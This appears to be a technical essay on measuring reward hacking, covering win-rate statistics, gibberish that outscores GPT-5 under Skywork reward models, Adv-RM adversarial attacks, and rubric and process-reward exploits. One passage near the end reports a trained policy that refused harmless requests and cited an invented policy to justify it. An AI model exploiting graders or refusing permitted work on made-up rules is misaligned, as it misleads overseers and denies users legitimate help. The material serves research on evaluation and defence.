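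The condition on L is hard to meet for long text. If a stronger model gives each token of its own answer just 1.1 times the probability that the small model does, their probabilities for a 200-token answer differ by a factor of about 190 million. With a single fixed reference, L is even larger, because it becomes one divided by the probability that the small model writes that exact answer. Sriraman and Block describe the condition as a convenience and leave open whether the theory needs it. For GPT-5 references, estimating p directly is more useful. This means sampling the policy before any optimisation and measuring the fraction of responses that already outscore each reference, which gives the baseline for any later win rate.

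An earlier analysis by Audrey Huang and colleagues found best-of-n statistically suboptimal at raising the expected true reward. Sriraman and Block find that it is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if n is well chosen. The examples behind the earlier result involve rare responses with very high true reward. Missing those lowers the mean reward a lot but hardly changes the win rate, much as policy B's score of 50 did little for its win rate. Sriraman and Block think win rate is the more natural goal when all the evidence consists of comparisons. That seems right for ordinary chat responses, but less so where a rare disaster is the main worry, as with Yu's −20.

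### Counting prompts and counting responses

Experiments often draw several responses per prompt, and the win rate depends on how they are counted. Suppose there are eight responses per prompt, and each has a 30% chance of outscoring its reference, independently of the others. Then 30% of responses win, but at least one response wins on 94% of prompts, and all eight win on almost none. Zhang and colleagues counted individual responses, comparing each with the single GPT-5 answer for its prompt.

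In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise studies of jailbreaks (attempts to make a language model comply with harmful requests) for comparing success rates that count different things. If a prompt counts as a success when any attempt works, making more attempts raises the rate even if the method is no better. They liken such comparisons to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one.

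Several responses to one prompt also carry less information than the same number of responses to different prompts, because all eight responses tend to win when the reference is easy to beat. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. If every prompt has the same number of responses, this amounts to computing one win rate per prompt and treating each win rate as one data point.

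Suppose 784 of 800 responses win, on 100 prompts with eight responses each. Treating all 800 as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If the 16 losses are spread over 16 prompts, the clustered standard error is about the same. If they are all eight responses to two prompts, it is 1.4 points, nearly three times as large. In Miller's own data, the clustered error was about 3 times the naive one on a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.9 times on a test that repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, and 1.1 times on another reading test. Simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gave average ratios of 1.4 to 2.1. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that accounts for clustering by resampling whole clusters instead of single answers.

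None of these methods helps when every response wins. The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), and the clustered version are both zero at p = 1, and every resample also has a 100% win rate, so the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples, which both keep a sensible width at 100%. They also found that the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions.

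If a share f of prompts would produce at least one loss in eight responses, the chance of seeing no losses on 100 prompts is (1 − f)^100. This drops to 5% at f = 3.0%, so the 95% upper limit on the share of such prompts is about 3%. Treating all 800 responses as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the share of responses that lose. The 3% limit is safe because the share of responses that lose can't exceed the share of prompts with a loss. The 0.4% limit holds only if the eight responses to a prompt are as informative as responses to eight new prompts, which is far from true when a policy writes nearly the same text every time.

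### One reference or several

Comparing several responses with the same reference also makes their results correlated. Suppose we compare a model with itself, so that the true win rate is 50%, on 100 prompts with eight responses each. If all eight responses to a prompt share one reference, an unusually good or bad reference shifts most of their results in the same direction. The standard error of the win rate is then 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 points if each response had its own reference. With shared references, the 800 comparisons are about as informative as 240 independent ones.

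More responses per prompt can't fix this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over more answers reduces only the prediction noise. A fixed reference acts like part of the question, so random variation in its score counts as data noise. In the example of a model compared with itself, the standard error would still be 2.9 points even with unlimited responses per prompt. More prompts or more references per prompt would reduce it further.

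One reference answer per prompt is enough to show that an attack outscores 100 particular GPT-5 answers, even if those answers happened to score unusually high or low. Showing that the attack outscores GPT-5 in general requires either several GPT-5 answers per prompt or an error estimate that accounts for having only one.

The mean reward gap has a statistical advantage because it compares scores on the same prompt. In the invented example, policy A's scores and the references' scores each range over 25 points. Treating them as two unrelated samples gives a standard error of about 11 points on the difference between their means, much larger than A's lead of 1. The three gaps are all exactly 1, so the paired standard error is zero. Three prompts are far too few to trust that zero, but pairing is still useful. Wang also recommends paired comparisons between two policies, noting that comparing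 only their separate win rates against a common reference model loses information. Two policies that each win 60% of the time may win on the same prompts or on quite different ones.

### What to state alongside a win rate

- Who or what ranked the responses, and whether anyone had optimised the responses against that judge.
- Where the references came from, and how many there were per prompt.
- Whether each response was a first attempt or the best of several, and what selected it.
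- How often the same policy beat the same references before optimisation.
- How ties counted.
- Whether the rate counts responses or prompts, and what made a prompt a success.
- The number of prompts, with an interval that treats the prompt as the unit.
- The mean and median reward gap, the largest gaps, and how much the scores of ordinary responses to one prompt vary.

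## Gibberish that scores above GPT-5's answers

The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's dog story came from an experiment with 100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model using only the reward model's score, and converted each response into non-language before the reward model scored it. They ran two versions of the attack, A and B, which convert the output differently. The converted responses look like scraps of several languages mixed with fragments of code.

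The main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is a good reward model by the usual standards. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained it on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley–Terry loss (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). On a private set of comparisons, it agreed with human judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The second target was a Qwen-based model from the same series, which scores 78.2 on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1 for the Llama model.

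A separate team (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) wrote the prompts for *NoveltyBench* to have many valid answers. The prompts include requests to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, name a capital city in Africa, tell a riddle and recommend a car. When eight of the benchmark's authors answered the question about the best car to get in 2023, each named a different car. GPT-5's answer to such a prompt is one of many good answers, and a good answer to the die roll can be a single number.

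For each prompt, GPT-5 wrote one answer and the attack model wrote eight responses. A response counted as a success if it scored above GPT-5's answer.

| Text scored | Llama reward model: mean score | Share above GPT-5 | Qwen reward model: mean score | Share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Attack A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |
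| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, gave attack A's success rate as 98.0% against both reward models, with the same mean scores.

These win rates come from the reward model that the attack trained against, but it's clear without human raters that scraps of code aren't a riddle.

The dog story is one of the harder cases for the attack. The gibberish version scored +43.75, almost exactly attack B's average, but GPT-5's story scored 13 points more than its average answer. The gap on that prompt was therefore 13.12, half of attack B's mean gap of 26.30. Taken literally, a gap of 13.12 means odds of about 500,000 to one in favour of the gibberish, and a gap of 26.30 means about 260 billion to one. Even if all 26 million training pairs had compared this gibberish with a GPT-5 answer, they couldn't have established odds as high as 260 billion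 to one.

None of this reflects badly on GPT-5. A better writer would have needed answers that scored 26 points higher than GPT-5's, on average, to match attack B. There is also no reason to think that +43.78 is the highest possible score. Attack A's scores levelled off about ten points lower on the same prompts and reward model, so a plateau in one search doesn't show that the search has reached the maximum.

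### Random text and the untrained attack

The Llama reward model does not give a response a high score just for being unfamiliar and long. This was tested with random responses, each made of 2,048 tokens (the maximum length of an attack response) drawn uniformly from the attack model's vocabulary. They averaged −3.42, and none of them outscored GPT-5.

An older experiment, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. The scores formed a single hump with a slight skew to the right, and showed no clear sign of the extreme outliers that would let someone find a very high score just by sampling many random strings.

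The high scores came from training, not from the conversion into non-language alone. Zhang and colleagues scored attack B's responses on the Llama reward model before training began. The responses averaged −18.15, and nine of the 800 (1.1%) outscored GPT-5's answers. Attack A started at a similar level, about −17 on the Llama reward model and −15 on the Qwen one. On the Llama model, its scores rose slowly for the first 500 training steps, then climbed quickly past those of the reference answers.

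Random tokens, attack B's untrained output and its trained output are all worthless as answers, and a person would have no reason to prefer any of them. Yet the Llama reward model's scores for them span 62 points, from −18.15 to +43.78, which is about three times the gap between its scores for random tokens and for GPT-5's answers.

The nine early successes probably gave training a starting point. Random tokens never outscored a reference, so most or all of the references presumably scored above −3. An untrained response that beat a reference must then have scored at least about 15 points above the untrained average. Reinforcement learning makes such outliers more likely and can then improve on them gradually.

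Sampling without training could in principle match attack A's win rate. If every untrained response had a 1.1% chance of outscoring its reference, the best of about 340 would win 97.6% of the time. This assumption favors sampling, because the nine successes may come from as few as two prompts. Many of those wins would also be narrow, whereas the trained attacks beat the references by an average of 16 and 26 points with single attempts.

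The 1.0% success rate of random tokens on the Qwen reward model means eight wins out of 800, which is exactly one prompt's worth. The scores that Zhang and colleagues list for the random tokens range from −9.05 to −6.87, so at least one of GPT-5's answers probably scored about as badly as random tokens. Either GPT-5 answered that prompt poorly or the reward model misjudged its answer, and in both cases an attack achieves little by beating that answer.

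### Where the attack fails

Attack B did worst on the Qwen reward model, where 743 of its 800 responses succeeded. At least one of the eight responses succeeded on 94 of the 100 prompts. All eight failed on the other six prompts, which accounts for 48 of the 57 failures. The remaining nine failures were spread over 94 prompts, so on nearly every prompt either almost all the responses succeeded or none did.

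Because the failures are clustered like this, the 92.9% figure has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Treating the 800 responses as independent would give 0.9 points.

The clustering suggests that the outcome depends mostly on how highly GPT-5's answer scored. On the dog story, the Qwen reward model gave attack B's gibberish +15.56 and GPT-5's story +14.38. That gap of 1.18 means odds of only about three to one in favor of the gibberish, and two ordinary responses might differ by as much. On another prompt, GPT-5's answer scored +18.50. Attack A beat it with +20.75, but attack B, which averages +14.81, may well have lost.

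With margins this thin, a second GPT-5 answer to the same prompt could have turned some wins into losses, or the reverse. This is much less of a concern for attack B on the Llama reward model, because the attack's average lead of 26 points is probably far larger than the variation in scores between GPT-5 answers to the same prompt. But even with no losses on 100 prompts, the attack could still fail on up to about 3% of similar prompts.

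### "Nearly doubling" the reference score

Zhang and colleagues describe attack A's mean of +33.64 as nearly doubling the reference mean of +17.48, and attack A's mean on the Qwen reward model as more than twice the reference's. These ratios, 1.92 and 2.08, have no meaning. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward model is arbitrary, and moving it changes the ratio:

| Change to every score | Llama: attack A ÷ GPT-5 | Qwen: attack A ÷ GPT-5 |
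|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 2.08 |
| Add 10 | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| Add 100 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| Subtract 8 | 2.70 | 73.8 |

All four rows describe the same two reward models, with the same rankings, gaps and loss on every training pair. In the first row, the attack on the Qwen model looks slightly more successful than the one on the Llama model, and in the second row the order is reversed. Subtracting 20 would make both reference means negative, so a ratio would no longer even look sensible.

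A ratio of gaps doesn't have this problem, and it doesn't depend on the unit of the scale either. A convenient denominator is the gap between random tokens and GPT-5's answers, which is 20.90 points on the Llama reward model. Attack A outscored GPT-5 by 0.77 times that gap, and attack B by 1.26 times.

On the Qwen reward model, the same calculation gives 0.54 for attack A and 0.42 for attack B. By this measure, the reward model with the better benchmark score failed by the wider margin. This is weak evidence about which model is easier to fool, because the two were attacked using different language models and random tokens from different vocabularies. But it does suggest that a six-point lead on RewardBench 2 gave no protection.

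The reference mean is also a poor summary of how GPT-5 scored. The two published examples from the Llama reward model have reference scores of +28.75 and +30.63, more than 11 points above the mean, and an example in the earlier version of the paper has +15.06. A response that scored +25 would be above GPT-5's mean but below the score of its dog story. Some of the variation in GPT-5's scores may reflect differences in answer quality, but some must come from the arbitrary constant for each prompt, and there is no way to separate the two.

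NoveltyBench had already described the same difficulty with an earlier Skywork reward model, calling its scores "difficult to interpret for humans". It converted them to a scale from 1 to 10, using 2,400 responses to another benchmark and GPT-4's ratings of quality. Such a scale is easier to read, but it would hide most of the attack's results, because an excellent answer and a piece of gibberish scoring 26 points higher would presumably both get 10.

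### Cutting the gibberish short

Zhang and colleagues also truncated attack responses at 256-token intervals and scored each version. Both reward models gave low or negative scores to versions shorter than 1,024 tokens. On the Llama reward model, the mean score was about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below the reference mean, but rose above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

They interpret this as a failure in which certain patterns trigger extreme scores only once the text is long enough. Length is at most part of the explanation, because random text of the same length scored −3.42. A response of 2,048 tokens also isn't unusually long for this reward model, since Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained it with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

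Another explanation is that the score depends on the ending. The attack model was rewarded for complete responses, so it wasn't trained to make the first 1,792 tokens score well by themselves. Removing the last 256 tokens both shortens the text and removes its ending, so this test can't separate the two effects. Ordinary answers may also lose points when cut off mid-sentence. Scoring GPT-5's longer answers without their last eighth would show how much of the jump is specific to gibberish.

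The test rules out one simple explanation, that each repetition of a rewarded pattern adds a little to the score. It also means that the success rates apply only to full-length responses. A developer who limits responses to 1,000 tokens would be safe from these texts, but a search under that limit might find others that work.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training, which would mean adding such gibberish to the training pairs as the rejected response. The reward model would learn quickly from these pairs at first, because the loss on the dog story pair would be 13.12, compared with 0.69 for a pair whose responses get equal scores. It is harder to predict whether the training would also lower the scores of new gibberish. Attacks A and B ended up with different patterns, so the Llama reward model has at least two weaknesses of this kind, and fixing one may not fix the other.

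### Would ordinary training end up here?

The attack shows that these texts exist and that a search can find them reliably. It doesn't show how often a developer's normal training run would find them, because Zhang and colleagues converted the output into non-language and switched off the KL penalty. Both changes removed constraints that normally keep a policy close to readable language.

The penalty alone could outweigh the reward gained from gibberish. Kwa and colleagues searched for 133-token strings that score highly on Starling 7B-alpha. The best had a log-probability of about −1,340 under an ordinary chat model, Llama 2 7B. A policy that moved from that chat model to writing this string every time would incur a penalty of 1,340 × β. A gain of 40 points would outweigh that penalty only if β were below about 0.03. The attack responses of Zhang and colleagues can be 15 times as long, which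 should make them even less probable, although repeated text becomes more probable once a language model has picked up the pattern.

This protection depends on developers using the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that several recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve results. They warn that dropping it when training with a learned reward model risks reward hacking.

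Even with no penalty, training would have to move a policy a long way from fluent English to reach this gibberish. The policy learns only from responses it writes, and it will never write a string with a log-probability of −1,340 by chance. It would have to get there through small changes, each of which raised the score. The low scores of untrained and shortened gibberish suggest that much of the text along the way would score badly, so training would tend to push the policy back. The attack model avoided this problem because it started out writing gibberish.

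The Llama reward model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers in all 800 comparisons was still a useful signal in ordinary training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used it to train two policies, which they tested on four benchmarks of chat and instruction following. The Llama policy's average score rose from 29.1 to 40.9, and the Qwen policy's rose from 34.3 to 52.3. Both finished slightly ahead of the official chat versions of the same models.

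That test was mild, however. It largely followed the setup of *BLEUBERI* (2025), a paper on using word overlap with a reference answer as the reward, and that setup limited responses to 512 tokens. Attack A's text scores poorly at that length. The policies therefore could not produce anything like the full-length gibberish, however highly the reward model would have scored it.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match in length. They trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and used no KL penalty because adding one had brought no improvement. The policies learned to exploit the language models that graded them, but in readable English. Those graders gave marks from 0 to 9 and weren't Skywork reward models, so gibberish may not have earned high scores from them.

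## When scoring above the reference counts as a failure

Zhang and colleagues could tell just by reading their gibberish responses that the high scores were a failure. But most text that outscores a reference is readable, so either the reward model overrates the response or the response really is better. Calling the high score a failure therefore requires showing, by an independent standard, that the response is worse than the reference.

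Score and quality can combine in four ways:

| | Better than the reference in fact | Worse than the reference in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above it | Policy summaries that labellers preferred to the Reddit posters' own | Gibberish set against GPT-5's dog story |
| Scores below it | A harmless reply set against a harmful one that the reward model overrates | Random tokens set against GPT-5's answers |

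The reward model scores the summaries and the random tokens correctly, but not the gibberish or the harmless reply. An attack success rate based only on scores would count the summaries and the gibberish the same way.

Attack studies mostly ignore good responses with low scores, since an attacker wants high scores. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) looks for both overrated bad responses and underrated good ones. It counts a failure when a response is clearly of the preferred or rejected kind but its score contradicts that. On two safety datasets, methods that ignored the reward model, such as random edits, could find overrated bad responses but not underrated good ones. A search guided by the reward model's own scores found both. A reward model that resists attacks well may therefore still score many good answers too low, and a policy trained on it would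 miss those improvements.

If scores have a maximum, an overrated response may only tie with a good one. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards based on rubrics. An AI judge checks a response against a list of criteria one by one, and the reward is the share of criteria met. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric covers only the capital. A fully correct answer would get the same marks, so comparing scores could not reveal the mistake. The paper therefore counts an attack as successful only if the response gets full marks and a separate judge confirms a defect that substantially lowers its quality.

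### A loose criterion and a strict one

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reward models whose scores have no maximum. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Disagreement between two reward models only suggests an error, so the researchers checked the results against an independent standard, using two criteria.

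Under the usual criterion, an attack succeeds if it produces two responses to a prompt that the reward model and the independent standard rank in opposite orders. If a reward model misranks 20% of ordinary pairs, those pairs meet the criterion without any attack.

The strict criterion compares one response with what the supervised model usually writes for the same prompt. If z is the number of standard deviations above the supervised model's average, the criterion requires

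z under the reward model > 0, and z under the independent standard < −1.96.

An attack counts as successful only if the response scores above the supervised model's average even though its quality is in the bottom few percent. Bukharin and colleagues call this the bottom 5%, but on a bell curve it is the bottom 2.5%. Because the reference is an average, one unusually weak answer from the supervised model can't make the attack look successful.

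They tested both criteria in a synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters and supplied the training labels for a smaller reward model, which was the target. These are the success rates on 128 test prompts:

| Method | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Plain over-optimisation | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |

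TextFooler shows why the strict criterion is useful. It swaps synonyms, which barely changes a response's quality, so small scoring errors can reverse the ranking of the original and altered versions. None of the apparent successes produced this way was a seriously bad response.

Plain over-optimisation means training a policy against the reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results. The policy had presumably learned to outscore the supervised model's average on most prompts, yet Bukharin and colleagues found that many of its responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. If the supervised model's scores followed a bell curve, about 2.5% of its responses would fall below the −1.96 line. The policy's 1.34% is no higher, so there is no sign that it wrote very bad responses more often than the supervised model. Counting high scores alone as failures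 would probably have given a high failure rate.

Adv-RM depends on pursuing both conditions at once. Its strict success rate on the training prompts was 92.9%. The rate fell to zero without the requirement that responses outscore the supervised average. It fell to 16.4% when the search gave no extra weight to a low score from the second reward model, presumably because many responses were then not bad enough.

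### Three public reward models and three kinds of judge

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that were near the top of RewardBench at the time. They had no true quality score for this test, so they used only the standard criterion, with human annotators and two AI judges as the independent standard. The annotators compared 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them, and could call a pair equal. The AI judges saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. The table gives Adv-RM's success rate, with the rate for plain over-optimisation in brackets.

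| Reward model attacked | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% (20%) | 99% (32%) | 99% (14%) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% (24%) | 71% (7%) | 24% (3%) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% (18%) | 76% (23%) | 82% (19%) |

Each reward model scored a different kind of text above the reference. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. These faults are not equally serious, since an answer without punctuation may still be correct and useful, but the standard criterion doesn't measure how much worse a response is than the reference.

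On the 70B model, human annotators confirmed more than three times as many failures as Llama 405B did. Llama 405B's verdicts would make the 70B model seem much harder to fool than the 340B model, but by the human judgements the two were about equally easy to fool. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that AI judges may miss failures because the same text fools them too. That would fit nonsense buried in a long answer, which is easy to overlook. The AI judges' figures may also be lower because a failure counted only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders.

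### Assuming that the reference is better

In adversarial training, each pair that includes an attack text needs a label for which response is better. Bukharin and colleagues labelled about 1,000 pairs without asking anyone to compare the responses. They always marked the supervised model's answer as preferred and the attack text as rejected.

As precautions, they kept only attack texts on which the two reward models disagreed far more than on ordinary responses, and they chose supervised answers that scored above the supervised model's average. Those scores came from the reward model being repaired, though it is probably more reliable on ordinary text than on attack text.

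The assumption is reasonable for text this odd. In the synthetic setting, attack texts that the two reward models disagreed on more tended to be of much lower quality (a correlation of −0.70). But the human results on the public reward models suggest that the assumption isn't always right. For two of the three models, annotators did not prefer the other response in about a fifth of pairs. Some of those pairs were probably ties, but a label that calls one response better is wrong for a tie too. The retraining experiments used different, smaller reward models, so their share of bad labels may have been higher or lower.

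The same shortcut would be harmful if developers applied it to everything that outscores the supervised model. Among the supervised model's own responses, disagreement between the reward models was almost uncorrelated with quality (−0.05). Only 7.59% of the over-optimised policy's test responses met even the standard criterion. Most of the others probably outscored the supervised answer without being worse, and labelling them as worse would teach the reward model to penalise improvement.

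The retrained reward models did behave better, which suggests that most of the labels were right. After two rounds the attack stopped working, and policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the attack texts, but accumulated wrong labels could have contributed.

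### Honest baselines and written certificates

A written standard can replace the assumption that the reference is better. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 169 tasks in which the question pushes for a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support, and an honest answer has to say so. Each task has a baseline answer meant to be honest and a certificate that lists what an honest answer must include and which claims it must not make.

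A language model writes a rubric for the task without seeing the certificate. An attacker model, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible, and an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores that answer and the baseline from 0 to 100. A verifier then checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if

score of the attack ≥ score of the baseline, and the attack breaks the certificate.

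One task was to give a single definitive probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention, so they don't support any figure. The rubric, which a Claude Sonnet model wrote, still gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the baseline explained that the documents don't allow an estimate and scored 36.

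Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 of the tasks. The share of rubrics that attacks exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks they chose because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. When they turned the certificates into rubrics, attacks exploited none of the 45.

That zero rate shows that a rubric can reward honest answers on these tasks, so the tasks don't make the failures inevitable. But the verifier used the same certificates as the rubric, so any mistake in a certificate would have affected both in the same way. With only 45 tasks, the true rate could also be as high as about 6%.

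The weaknesses matter less under milder selection. In a small test on 18 of the hard tasks, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each, and the judge used the rubric to pick the best one. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the judge never picked a dishonest one. Across all 18 tasks, 27.8% of the selected answers broke the certificate, compared with 44.4% of answers picked at random.

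### What happened when only the verifier changed

Of 2,100 attack answers with complete records, the verifier classified 522 as breaking the certificate. Only eight of those scored below the baseline, so the score condition did little to limit the count. The result depended mostly on how the verifier evaluated the certificate.

Qin and colleagues tested three different models as the verifier on 45 attack answers, keeping the rubrics, scores and certificates fixed. The attack had scored at least as high as the baseline in 44 of the 45 cases.

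| Verifier | Attacks that broke the certificate | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34 | 75.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 30 | 66.7% |

The attack success rate would have been 98% on scores alone, but with the second condition it was between a third and three-quarters. Depending on the verifier, 10 to 29 of the answers matched or beat the baseline's score without breaking the certificate.

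All three verifiers agreed that 15 answers broke the certificate and that nine did not. They disagreed about the other 21, nearly half of the total, although they used the same written rules. In an earlier check, one of the benchmark's authors rated 40 answers without seeing the Opus verifier's verdicts and agreed with it on 38. Those 40 did not include the disputed answers, and no human has settled which verifier was right about them.

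GPT-5.6-sol also rejected three of the 45 baselines, which the other two verifiers had accepted. An audit confirmed that all three departed from their certificates. One left out required cautions about a small study of a single organisation, another credited a figure to the wrong organisation, and the third omitted a required value. If the baseline and the attack both break the certificate, the attack's higher score doesn't show that the rubric penalised honesty, so the reference answer needs the same check as the response that beats it.

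### Correct answers as the standard

In mathematics, the correct final answer can provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used this standard in *Reward Under Attack* to test process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of the whole response. They trained a small policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. They ran this once with Skywork's reward model and once with Qwen's, both of which give scores between 0 and 1.

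With the Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of problems solved never exceeded 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate reasoning that looked careful but was wrong. The Skywork model is a process reward model meant to estimate the probability that a solution will succeed, so an average above 0.8 should mean that about 80% of solutions are correct. Comparing the average score with the share of problems solved is enough to show that the scores are far too high, even without a reference answer.

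With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and stop. This process reward model is meant to find the first mistake in a solution, and the sentence contains none, so the perfect score is arguably right. It is a failure only because the developer wanted the problem solved. The independent standard therefore has to match what the developer wants, which may be more than the reward model was built to measure.

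The Skywork run doesn't show that training made the policy worse at mathematics. The policy's accuracy was close to zero throughout, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model had little chance of solving these problems. Exploiting the process reward model was therefore almost the only way it could raise its score. On easier problems, the same reward might have improved accuracy more.

Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the gain came from style. On problems from the 2025 competition, the Skywork model gave the untrained policy's solutions an average of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641. When another model reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, so most of the drop seems to come from phrasing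 that the policy had learned because it scored well. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it isn't necessarily progress in mathematics, because the reworded solutions can still be wrong.

### When the standard is another model

Outside mathematics, the independent standard is usually another language model, and one can fairly object that this model can also be wrong about a response. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge, and notes that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

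A judge that is too harsh reports failures that didn't happen, while one that is too lenient misses real failures. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of error rates, judges that grade by rubric mostly err by accepting criteria that weren't met. On science questions, a weak judge wrongly accepted a criterion in 19.8% of verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%. If the independent standard is also too lenient, the measured failure rate will tend to be too low.

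Using several judges and counting only unanimous rejections guards against false alarms. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using three leading models from different companies to check criteria that a policy had newly satisfied according to its training judge. When a weak judge supplied the reward on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

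Agreement among judges is less reassuring when they all use the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three models to compare medical answers from the policy trained with the stronger judge with those from the model it started from. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. Most of the rubric's points were for including content, and few penalised errors or padding. A more accurate judge using that rubric would have made the same mistake, so an independent standard must not rely on the original judge or its criteria.

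The worst case is a standard that shares the reward model's weakness. In their study of reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues used a large model as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it, including its reasoning. Policies trained against these smaller judges also scored very highly with the gold-standard model. They would have passed the two-condition test, because both judges gave them high scores. One of these policies also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons in a public benchmark judged by a third model, GPT-4.1.

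The model refused harmless requests, cited an invented policy that forbade them, and then praised the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues discovered this pattern by reading the responses, and it appeared in more than 100 examples. They then changed the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the pattern, but the judge still didn't catch it.

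## Win rates against a fixed model, as scored by an AI judge

The policy that learned to refuse harmless requests won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark. Such benchmarks are the usual way to test language models on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. One model, the anchor, answers a fixed set of prompts in advance. Each other model answers the same prompts, an AI judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the model's score is its win rate against the anchor.

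Using an anchor reduces the number of judgements needed. Comparing every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts takes 173,250 judgements, while comparing 21 of them with the remaining one takes only 15,750. However, the ranking then depends on the choice of anchor as well as the choice of judge.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) describes AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo is both the fixed model and the judge. The judge sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a full run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes.

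The first version compared answers with those of a weaker model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4's own answers won 95.3% of the time, which left almost no room for better models to score higher. Against GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4's win rate was 23.6%, and that of the small Alpaca 7B model fell from 26.5% to 2.6%. The judge changed too, but most of the drop presumably comes from the stronger comparison model, so a win rate means little without knowing which model it was measured against.

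The documentation also reports how well judges agree with people. Four people each compared the same pairs of answers to about 650 instructions. A single person agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, and the first version's GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time. By this measure, the AI judge is at least as good as one person. But a rule that always picks the longer answer scored 62.2%, so a score in this range isn't hard to reach. The documentation advises against relying on the benchmark for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

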